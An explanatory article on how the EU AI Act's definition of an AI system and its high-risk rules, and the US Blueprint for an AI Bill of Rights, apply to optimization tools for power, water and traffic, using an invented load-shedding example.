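# The EU AI Act and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: what they require of infrastructure optimization tools and what they leave to sector rules

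## The two documents and the tools they are applied to

The EU AI Act is a European Union regulation that sets rules for artificial intelligence and backs them with fines. It binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, states five principles and creates no legal duties. Both documents deal with software that can harm people or cut them off from services they need. They are relevant to optimization tools, the programs utilities and cities use to schedule power plants, pumps and traffic signals, because these schedules also determine who waits and, in a shortage, who goes without.

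### A law and a statement of principles

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the Council and the Parliament then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The EU published the final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

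*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act two years later. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. A footnote in the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May in the European Parliament's timeline cannot be right.

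The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public page on the law, begins its case for legislation with the problem that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. They therefore cannot easily tell whether it disadvantaged someone unfairly, and older laws give only partial protection. The Commission's two examples are a hiring decision and an application for public benefits.

The Act grades AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet a long set of requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly carry disclosure duties, and all other systems carry almost no duties. The first high-risk example on the European Commission page is a safety component in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger life and health. The Act was therefore meant to cover infrastructure from the start, but how much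 it covers depends heavily on the term "safety component", which the 2026 amendment redefined.

The fines follow the same grading. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99(4) of the Act, which is more relevant to a utility, caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. In both cases, the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. For certain high-risk systems, Mills also reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds 23,850 to 40,400 euros to the cost of each system.

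The Blueprint came from an advisory office with no power to make such rules. Its staff spent about a year on panels, listening sessions and written comments before releasing the text on 4 October 2022. They had in mind hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old discrimination, and patient-care systems that proved unsafe. The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative for people an automated system fails. A much longer companion part suggests how to put each principle into practice.

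A legal notice at the front of the Blueprint describes it as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy. No agency could fine a company for ignoring it, and the next administration removed it from the White House website. Anyone who uses it today treats it as a voluntary checklist.

The cases that motivate both documents are decisions about individuals, such as an applicant, a borrower or a patient. A tool that schedules a network makes decisions about power lines, reservoirs or junctions, which affect people as residents of a district. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in applying either document to infrastructure.

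### Product-safety law and the people it binds

Earlier EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, regulate how organizations handle data or run online platforms. The Act takes a different approach, which *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces to the EU's product safety rules, which cover toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, the legislator sets essential requirements in general terms. The manufacturer checks the product against them, which is called conformity assessment, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Public authorities inspect afterward. Some products must be assessed by an outside body. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment, so the supplier of a high-risk tool for a power grid or a waterworks assesses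 its own product.

The Act uses the term "provider" for the role that a manufacturer has in product-safety law. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users, which is convenient but can mislead. A water company that commissions a pump scheduler from a contractor and runs it under the company's own name is both provider and deployer, even though it wrote none of the code.

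Under Article 25 of the Act, the role of provider also passes to a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not previously high-risk. For example, a utility that buys a general scheduling package and turns it into the safety system for a substation takes on the provider's duties. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A supplier avoids this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a cautious software firm will presumably include that statement in every contract.

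Optimization tools often contain a calculation engine that a separate firm licenses to the provider. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with that firm, setting out the information and technical access the firm will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt.

The essential requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test a pump scheduler against. Harmonized standards are meant to provide the missing detail. They are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for standards under the Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee of CEN, the general standards body, and CENELEC,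 the electrotechnical one, is responsible for the work.

When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and may publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. Once it does, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts this must prove otherwise. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider without one must work out and defend its own reading of the law.

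### The timetable and the missing standards

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed.

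In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, and any remaining comments would be held over for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

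The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them through an amendment that entered into force six days before that date. According to Recital 40 of the amendment, they did so because standards and guidance were late, many national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the date would have raised the cost of compliance without good cause.

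| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including a duty to support AI literacy among staff, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules outside the high-risk chapter; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
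| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, listed in Annex I |

For most software that runs power, water or traffic, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every identical unit of a type and model once the first is on the market, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Utilities keep control software for a long time, so this exemption could matter more to them than the postponement. Recital 39, which explains the exemption, does not mention retraining a model on new data, an obvious borderline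 case. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is.

Only one standard has taken legal effect so far: EN 18286, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The standard applies to all sectors and describes how a provider should organize its work, but it gives no test for whether a particular schedule is safe or fair. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports that the joint committee has published 18 documents and is preparing 35 more. The count of 18 overstates progress because it includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

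The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026). EN 18286 took about a year from the start of public consultation to take legal effect. At that pace, the risk standard would be usable around September 2027, about three months before providers have to comply. The new dates are fixed in the law and will not change automatically if the drafts are delayed again.

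Outsiders have difficulty following any of this. A copy of the German draft costs at least 173.40 euros. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request that the Commission ensure the standards bodies work more openly.

### What an optimization tool does

An optimization tool searches for the best value of a stated goal within stated limits. The goal is written as an objective function, a formula whose value the tool makes as small or as large as it can. The limits are called constraints, and any acceptable answer must satisfy them. The part of the tool that searches is called the solver.

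Suppose a grid operator needs 100 MW for the next hour. One plant can deliver up to 80 MW at 40 euros per megawatt-hour, and another up to 60 MW at 90 euros. The objective function is the total cost. The constraints are the two capacities and the rule that supply must equal demand. The solver assigns 80 MW to the cheaper plant and 20 MW to the other, for a total of 5,000 euros. If the power line from the cheaper plant can carry only 70 MW, that limit is another constraint, and it raises the lowest possible cost for the hour by 500 euros, to 5,500.

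Anyone could do this sum by hand, but the problem gets harder as it grows and when choices are all or nothing. Forty switches, each on or off, allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. A common method, branch and bound, splits the combinations into groups and calculates a cost that no combination in a group can go below. If that limit is no lower than the cost of the best plan found so far, the solver discards the whole group without checking each combination in it. If the search runs to the end, it produces a plan and a proof that no cheaper one exists.

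The proof covers only the formula. A consideration that appears in neither the objective function nor the constraints affects the plan only by accident. If the people responsible for a network care about how the burden falls across districts, someone has to include that in the objective function or the constraints.

### Four kinds of tool

In the simplest design, engineers write the objective function and every constraint by hand, and the tool learns nothing from data. Water companies schedule pumps this way. The solver fills the reservoirs when electricity is cheap, while keeping the water above a minimum level and limiting how often a pump starts. A reviewer can read the whole model.

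Some calculations are too slow for a solver to repeat throughout its search. A grid operator wants a plan that would survive the loss of any single line, and on a network with 1,000 lines this means 1,000 extra power-flow calculations for each candidate plan. The solver can instead use a learned approximation, in which a neural network trained on thousands of cases solved by the slow method estimates the flows almost instantly. The operator can still run the full calculation once, on the final plan. This check is useful because a learned approximation is most reliable in conditions that resemble its training data, and severe shortages are unusual.

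In a third design, machine learning supplies the inputs. To decide which power plants should run tomorrow, an operator needs forecasts of demand and wind. A model trained on past weather and consumption produces them, and an ordinary solver then uses them as if they were certain. If the model regularly underestimates demand in one part of the network, that part will run short even if the formula and the solver are correct, and an audit of the formula alone would miss the problem.

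A controller trained by reinforcement learning does not search through alternatives when it makes a decision. For traffic signals, developers build a simulated street network and define a reward, such as a penalty for every second a vehicle waits. The program tries out signal changes over many simulated days and adjusts itself toward those that earn more reward. In operation, it maps sensor readings directly to the next signal phase. The reward serves as the objective function during training, but no one can later point to a calculation that compared the alternatives for a particular signal change. Hard limits, such as never showing green to two crossing streams of traffic, usually sit in a separate device that the controller cannot override.

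The Act's definition determines whether each of these tools is an "AI system". The 2026 amendment suggests that legislators were not thinking only of machine learning. Its Annex XIV lists codes that determine which kinds of AI an outside assessment body may examine, and one code covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". Another covers systems that learn from their environment, which fits the traffic controller. The codes only sort systems that already meet the definition, so they cannot show that a given pump scheduler does.

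### Three feeders and ten shortages

A simple invented case makes the duties in both documents easier to judge. A company runs a city's electricity network. Three of its feeders, local power lines that each serve one district and can be switched off as a unit, carry 30 MW each. Over one winter the city has ten one-hour shortages. In each, the company must disconnect exactly one feeder, which an optimization tool selects. This is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep demand within supply and prevent the whole network from failing.

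The tool works from the value of lost load, an estimate in money of what an outage costs the customers who suffer it.

| Feeder | Load | Value of lost load | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | 4,000 euros per MWh | The poorest of the three |
| B | 30 MW | 6,000 euros per MWh | |
| C | 30 MW | 8,000 euros per MWh | |

Let *x*(*f*, *t*) equal 1 if feeder *f* is off during shortage *t*, and 0 if it stays on. Let *V*(*f*) be the feeder's value of lost load. One feeder without power for one hour means 30 MWh that customers do not receive. The objective function is then the total cost of the outages:

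minimize the sum of *V*(*f*) × 30 MWh × *x*(*f*, *t*) over all feeders and all shortages

There is one constraint for each shortage:

*x*(A, *t*) + *x*(B, *t*) + *x*(C, *t*) = 1

With three options in each of ten hours, the company has 59,049 possible plans, and a laptop can check them all. The values of lost load are more questionable than the search. Analysts often derive them from surveys of what customers would pay to avoid an outage, or from the economic output an outage would stop, and both methods tend to give poor residential districts low values. The company knows that feeder A serves its poorest customers, but neither the objective function nor the constraints include that fact.

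## Deciding whether an optimization tool is an AI system under the EU Act

The company that runs the three feeders must first determine whether its load-shedding tool is an "AI system". If it is not, the Act imposes no duties on the company for the tool, however unevenly the outages fall. The definition, in Article 3(1), has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment changed other definitions but not this one.

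### The seven elements

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, C(2025) 5053, 29 July 2025) divides the definition into seven elements.

| Element | Meaning | The load-shedding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Autonomy | Works with some independence from people | Yes: it selects a feeder by itself |
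| Adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but need not | No, which makes no difference |
| Objectives | Explicit, such as a cost function, or implicit in training data | Yes: to minimize the cost of outages |
| Inference | Works out from its input how to generate outputs | Disputed |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like | Yes: a decision, or a recommendation if a person must approve it |
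| Influence | Outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings | Yes: a district loses power |

Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, turned these elements into a questionnaire and found that most of them exclude very little. Even a tax calculator runs on a machine, has an objective, produces outputs and influences something. The Commission also sets a low bar for autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in every input is autonomous enough if it then produces the output by itself, so a tool that names a feeder after a dispatcher enters the size of a shortage qualifies. In practice, only the inference requirement is likely to keep an optimization tool outside the Act.

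The Commission also separates a system's objective from its intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies it. The load-shedding tool's objective is to minimize the cost of outages, while its purpose is to keep the whole network from failing. The purpose doesn't affect whether the tool infers, but it matters when a company assesses whether an AI system is high-risk.

### Inference and recital 12

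A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law that guides interpretation but creates no duties. Recital 12 of the Act gives inference two meanings. One is the process of obtaining outputs, which the Commission associates mainly with use. The other is the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, which it associates mainly with development. An element of the definition of an AI system need not be present in both phases, so a neural network that stopped learning before a utility installed it can still be an AI system.

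Recital 12 names two kinds of techniques that enable inference. These are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from encoded knowledge or a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved". It excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

An ordinary solver fits both descriptions. The objective function and constraints of a pump scheduler are a symbolic representation of a task, and the solver uses them to derive a schedule that nobody wrote. But people defined every step of branch and bound, and the solver carries out those steps automatically. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, noted the same contradiction for expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI although people write their rules.

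An earlier draft of the Act would have settled the question by listing optimization among AI techniques. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the Act and its related documents named three groups of techniques, the third of which included "search, and optimisation methods". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) reports that the list was in an annex to the Commission's first draft, and that critics objected that it would cover a great deal of conventional software. The Council replaced it with two recitals on machine learning and on logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and the final text defines an AI system without naming any technique. This history gives a company only a weak argument that the legislators meant to exclude optimization, because they dropped the whole list, including machine learning, which nobody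 thinks they meant to exclude.

### The exclusion for optimization

In paragraphs 42 to 45 of the guidelines, the Commission excludes optimization systems from the definition of an AI system if they improve mathematical optimization, or if they speed up and approximate established methods. The exclusion covers machine learning models that stand in for a function or parameter in an optimization problem, as long as they maintain performance. It also covers models that supply a learned search strategy.

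The Commission places two uses of machine learning outside the definition. In weather forecasting, a model can approximate cloud processes that a physics-based simulation would take too long to calculate. In satellite communication, models can predict network traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth to the satellite's transponders, the units that relay signals. The Commission excludes the satellite models because they perform similarly to established methods.

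The satellite example closely resembles a power grid. In both, an operator uses software to divide a limited resource among regions with different levels of demand. The example does not depend on which region receives too little.

Some of these systems adjust themselves automatically. In paragraph 45, the Commission accepts this where the adjustments improve computational performance, which it contrasts with adjustments to a system's decision-making model. It writes only that systems that make the first kind of adjustment "may" be excluded.

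### Where the guidelines conflict

In paragraph 39, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI. But in paragraph 48, it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a search method that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. Branch and bound searches through combinations in much the same way. A provider can therefore cite paragraph 39 to argue that its branch-and-bound solver is an AI system, or paragraph 48 to argue that it isn't.

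Paragraph 24 gives the optimization of a cost function as an example of an explicit objective. The example establishes that an optimization tool meets the fourth element of the definition, but a tool must also infer to qualify as an AI system. The example is therefore only a minor inconsistency, although critics cite it alongside the others.

The conflict over forecasts is more serious for utilities. In paragraph 55, the Commission describes AI systems that estimate energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumer behavior. The satellite system also predicts demand with machine learning but is outside the Act. The only difference in the text is performance, since the Commission describes the energy forecasts as more accurate and the satellite system as about as good as what came before. If that is the test, a vendor brings its tool under the Act by making its forecasts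 more accurate, but not by making them faster.

The Commission does not explain how to measure performance. A learned approximation is less reliable in severe shortages than in ordinary hours, so whether it "maintains performance" can depend on which hours the provider chooses to test.

The Commission excludes these models because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing. It also contradicts paragraph 46 of the guidelines, where the Commission defines basic data processing as work that involves no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage and uses no machine learning. No learned approximation can meet that definition. Engineers will therefore classify the same neural network differently depending on whether they apply paragraph 42 or paragraph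 46.

The Commission suggests many years of established use as a practical sign that a system performs basic data processing. Data Protection Report gives a possible reason, which is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. That reason is sound as far as it goes, but the Commission does not specify whether the particular system must be old or only its method. For example, a tool may use branch and bound, which dates from 1960, with a year-old neural network to speed it up. Long use also does not show who bears the burden, since a utility can apply the same formula for decades and disconnect the same district each time.

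### Logistic regression and the case for a narrow definition

Much of the criticism concerns logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. People choose the form of the equation, and data determine the weight of each input. The Commission names linear and logistic regression in paragraph 42 as examples of established optimization methods. This is odd, because both are estimation methods that use optimization to find their weights.

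The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organization, responded the day after the Commission first released the guidelines in February 2025. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression falls outside the Act only when it serves to improve an optimization method. On this reading, a regression that helps decide who receives public assistance is covered because it adjusts a decision-making model. The ICCL also says that how long a system has been in use is irrelevant. Villalobos-Quesada also reads the guidelines' sentence on regression narrowly, as probably referring to software that speeds up the computation of regressions.

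This affects the load-shedding tool if the company obtained the values of lost load by fitting a logistic regression to customers' survey answers. The formula that selects a feeder would then contain numbers that a model derived from data.

Poretschkin and Naeven tested how much such details matter. They grade systems by how far data shape them, from level 0, where people fix everything, to level 4, where a neural network also learns its own way of representing the inputs. Plain logistic regression is at level 1. They built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, algorithms chose the variables and the brackets within each one, such as the income bands. For the second, the researchers made these choices with the help of statistical tables. Both scorecards used logistic regression to set the points. The first reached level 3, which closely matches recital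 12's description of an AI system. The second stayed at level 1, where the guidelines leave room to classify a system either way. Yet given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each scorecard ranked them correctly about 85% of the time.

In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses a simpler technique to avoid the law but still makes decisions with serious consequences. They are particularly concerned about rule-based systems whose rules incorporate the results of statistics or machine learning. One of their examples is COMPAS, which estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. They would rather judge a system by how limited people's control over it is than by how complex its technique is.

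The case for a narrow definition starts with recital 12, whose stated aim is to distinguish AI from simpler traditional software. If any calculation that fits a parameter or searches for a minimum were AI, the term would cover much ordinary engineering and statistical software. Villalobos-Quesada found that uncertainty already makes organizations too cautious, and that treating simple statistical tools as AI creates work with little benefit. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* says the guidelines give some assurance that the law is not meant to cover many "traditional" computing systems.

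The Commission's aim is sound, but its method is hard to defend. A rule that excluded hand-written models and included anything trained on data would also be narrow, and an engineer could apply it. The Commission instead excludes some trained models because of their purpose, and explains the exclusion with a term that does not fit them.

The dispute has little practical effect for most tools, and Linklaters' *EU* calls the question largely academic outside the uses that the Act regulates closely. Data Protection Report therefore advises companies to check first whether a use could be high-risk, and to examine the definition only if it could. A load-shedding tool plainly could be high-risk.

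### Who can settle the meaning

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, and it has not yet interpreted Article 3(1). The three references that have reached it under the Act all come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria.

In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether a mobile customer may find out how an algorithm calculated a bill. None of its seventeen questions concerns the meaning of "AI system". On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed a second dispute between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

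The third case, a dispute between two insurers, is closer to engineering software. An expert witness used a program that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian court asks whether software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system when a court relies on the result. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, notes that on a literal reading the answer is no, because the relevant category covers tools for judicial authorities and an expert is not one. The Court of Justice could therefore answer the question without deciding what an AI system is. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, sees structural problems in this case and the first Yettel case.

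No revision of the guidelines has resolved the conflicts. When the European Commission first released them, it promised updates as new questions arose (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). In September 2026, Villalobos-Quesada was still using the July 2025 text.

The 2026 amendment offers indirect evidence that an optimization tool can be an AI system. Annex XIV includes a code for systems based on search and optimization, and the European Union kept a rule in Article 10(6) for high-risk AI systems whose developers train no model. The legislators evidently believed that such untrained systems exist, but they may have been thinking of expert systems, and neither provision widens the definition in Article 3(1).

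### Classifying the four designs

The traffic-signal controller trained by reinforcement learning is clearly an AI system. The Commission lists reinforcement learning among the machine-learning techniques covered by recital 12. The exclusion for faster calculation does not apply, because the controller learned how to make decisions. Switching off learning before installation makes no difference, because the definition does not require adaptiveness.

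A scheduler that takes its demand forecasts from a trained model is quite likely an AI system too, since paragraph 55 describes almost exactly this kind of forecast. Using an ordinary solver after the forecast does not help the provider's case for exclusion. Poretschkin and Naeven give the whole system the inference level of its highest-level component, and Data Protection Report doubts that a system combining optimization with other techniques would qualify for the exclusion. The satellite example is the best argument on the other side, but to use it, a vendor would have to maintain that its forecasts are no better than those of the established method, which would be awkward to say in its marketing. A scheduler that simply assumes last week's average demand is different, because the Commission treats such averages as too simple to count.

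Whether a solver with a learned approximation inside it is an AI system depends on how much weight the guidelines carry. They place it outside the definition, provided that its performance holds up, so a company that follows them can be moderately confident. The argument is stronger if the operator runs the full calculation on the final plan, because the neural network then only speeds up the search. The wording of the Act alone gives little reason for confidence, because the network learned from data and a deep neural network is at the top of Poretschkin and Naeven's scale. A court that started from recital 12 could easily reach the opposite result.

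The hand-written pump scheduler probably falls outside the definition of an AI system, though confidence in this conclusion is low. The scheduler learns nothing, people wrote the whole model, and the industry has used such methods for decades. It would also be strange to exclude a neural network that imitates an optimization method but include the method itself. However, paragraph 39 and the code in Annex XIV both explicitly mention optimization, which weighs against this conclusion.

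The load-shedding tool is a simpler version of the same design. No constraint links one shortage to another, so the cheapest plan is always to disconnect the feeder with the lowest value of lost load, which is feeder A. A spreadsheet can find it by sorting three numbers, and the Commission gives standard spreadsheets as an example of basic data processing. If people set the three values by hand, we can be fairly confident that the tool is outside the Act, even though it cuts off the poorest district in all ten shortages. Adding a trained forecast of when shortages will occur would probably bring the tool under the Act without changing which feeder it disconnects.

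### Evidence an operator should keep

The Act does not require a company to document why a program is not an AI system, but a company that relies on an exclusion may have to defend it to an authority, perhaps years after the engineers who built the tool have left. Villalobos-Quesada's questionnaire is a usable template for recording the reasoning. The company answers yes or no on each element of the definition and justifies each answer in writing, with separate answers about development and use for autonomy and inference. The questionnaire does not guarantee a result, and it left open whether a logistic regression that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease is an AI system.

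For a hand-written model, the company should keep each version of the objective function and constraints and record where every number in them came from. The values of lost load need particular care, because a reviewer will want to know whether a person set them or a model produced them. The company could support an argument from established use by naming the solver and giving evidence of how long the industry has used the solver's method.

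If the tool uses a learned approximation, the company should run it and the full calculation on the same cases, including past shortages, and keep both sets of results. Figures on speed alone do not show that the approximation maintained performance. If the company considers a forecasting model too simple to be AI, it should compare the model with a plain average. If the model does much better, the company can no longer rely on paragraph 49.

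A vendor may replace a formula with a trained model in a routine update. The contract should therefore require notice of such changes, and the company should repeat the assessment when it receives notice. The file should also identify which version of the Commission's guidelines it relies on, since the Commission can revise them without a change in the law.

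## Deciding whether the tool is high-risk under the EU Act

If the company adds a trained forecast of shortages to its load-shedding tool, the tool probably becomes an AI system, but the Act's main duties apply only if it is also high-risk. The European Parliament's research service describes two routes to that status. The first covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices, and matters mostly for AI inside vehicles and machines. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, which is the better starting point for a network operator.

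Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used" as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The company therefore has to ask whether its tool is a safety component in one of these six sectors. The European Commission adds the condition that the operator is a critical entity. A tool that meets all these conditions can still avoid high-risk classification under an exception in Article 6(3).

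It is usually easy to tell whether a tool falls in a listed sector. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tie each sector to an EU list of essential services. For electricity, the list covers generation, transmission, distribution, storage and market operation, so a company that runs a city's feeders is in the sector. Water includes the collection and treatment of waste water. Point 2 does not cover oil, hydrogen or AI in the nuclear parts of a power plant, but it could cover AI in the plant's electrical parts.

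The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published as of early December. The developments Uuk (2026) lists in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November include a draft template for fundamental rights assessments but no final classification guidelines. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines will not be binding but expects national authorities to follow them.

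### Two ways to be a safety component

Article 3(14) defines a safety component, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expanded the definition. It now reads as follows, part by part. A safety component is a component of a product or of an AI system that meets one of two tests:

- **Purpose test:** it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system".
- **Failure test:** its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

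Under the new final part, a component passes the purpose test if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators did not change the failure test.

According to recital 7 of the amendment, the European Union changed the definition because the old one left providers unsure whether their systems qualified and risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. The recital then lists functions that do not count as safety functions, including "performance optimisation", service efficiency, automation and convenience. This list has two limits that matter to vendors of optimization software. It covers only systems meant *solely* for such functions, and it concerns only the purpose test. The recital introduces its explanation of a safety function with "First", but no second point follows, perhaps because the negotiators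 dropped a passage about failure.

The European Commission explains the failure test in the draft's chapter on regulated products. AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, not to provide safety, but it is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. AI that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only lead to a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission applies the same reasoning to lift doors and to crop spraying, where a system meant to save chemicals can be a safety component if it might spray people nearby.

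Failure here includes crashes, false alarms, missed alarms, late outputs and performance that drifts over time. The danger has to be realistic, and financial loss, inconvenience and "minor service degradation" do not count.

### Two readings of a load-shedding tool

The argument against high-risk status is that the tool only optimizes performance. All three feeders carry 30 MW, so the network gets the same relief whichever one the tool selects, and the choice affects only the cost of the outage and who bears it. On this reading, a mistake means that a different district loses power for an hour.

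The opposite argument is that load shedding exists to prevent blackouts. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. Generators then disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse, and the whole city can lose power. A vendor that advertises its tool as protection against blackouts has described something very close to a safety function, and the Commission counts sales material as evidence of a system's purpose. The failure test may apply even if the vendor makes no such claim. If the forecast predicts a shortage of 20 MW and the real one is 40 MW, disconnecting one 30 MW feeder leaves the network 10 MW short. If the software freezes, it disconnects no feeders. A blackout would endanger people who depend on ventilators at home or are crossing a junction when the traffic signals fail.

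The first reading fits a design in which the control room or an automatic device decides to cut 30 MW and the tool selects the feeder. The second fits a design in which the tool predicts the shortage, decides how much to cut and operates the switches itself. The invented tool belongs to the first design, because its constraint fixes the number of feeders in advance. A company could easily move from one design to the other through a few software updates without anyone reopening the classification.

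A power-plant scheduler is a similar case. Its purpose is to save money, but a bad schedule could overload a line. Normally a protective relay switches off a line carrying too much current before the line is damaged, and operators can check the schedule with a full power-flow calculation. If neither the relay nor the check depends on the scheduler, a scheduling error costs money but endangers nobody.

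Neither test covers the fairness problem. If the tool's records wrongly show that nobody on feeder A uses medical equipment, the resulting disconnection could count as a malfunction that endangers people. But when the tool disconnects feeder A in all ten shortages because A has the lowest value of lost load, it is working as designed, so there is no failure to assess.

### The narrower test in the draft guidelines

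For infrastructure, the European Commission sets out a stricter test in paragraphs 178 to 206 of the draft. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by reducing a risk of physical harm to people or physical damage to property. Paragraph 181 excludes systems that are merely supportive, informational, organizational or "optimisation-oriented", such as those that optimize cost or efficiency.

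Paragraph 184 then treats an AI system as a safety component in critical infrastructure only if it performs one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating the consequences of harm, or supervising another safety system. All six are purposes, and the paragraph drops the failure test that the Commission applies to gas appliances and lifts.

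There is some support for a narrower reading. Almost any program in a grid control room could hurt someone by failing at the wrong moment, so a literal failure test might cover most of them. Recital 55 of the Act also describes safety components as systems that *directly* protect something. The words "intended to be used" in point 2 suggest that classification should depend on the tool's purpose.

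That last argument fails because Article 6(1), the product route, also refers to AI "intended to be used as a safety component", and the European Commission applies the failure test there. Recital 55 is also less helpful than it looks. It mentions systems that protect the physical integrity of infrastructure "or the health and safety of persons and property", but the Commission's infrastructure test requires protection of physical integrity in every case. The legislators adopted the new Article 3(14) seven weeks after the draft appeared, and they kept the failure test. The Commission's public summary of the Act also identifies safety components by what could happen if they failed.

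The wording of the Act therefore favors the broader reading, but the draft is a better guide to what a national authority will do. A company that relies on the draft is probably safe from its regulator, but less safe if a dispute reaches the Court of Justice.

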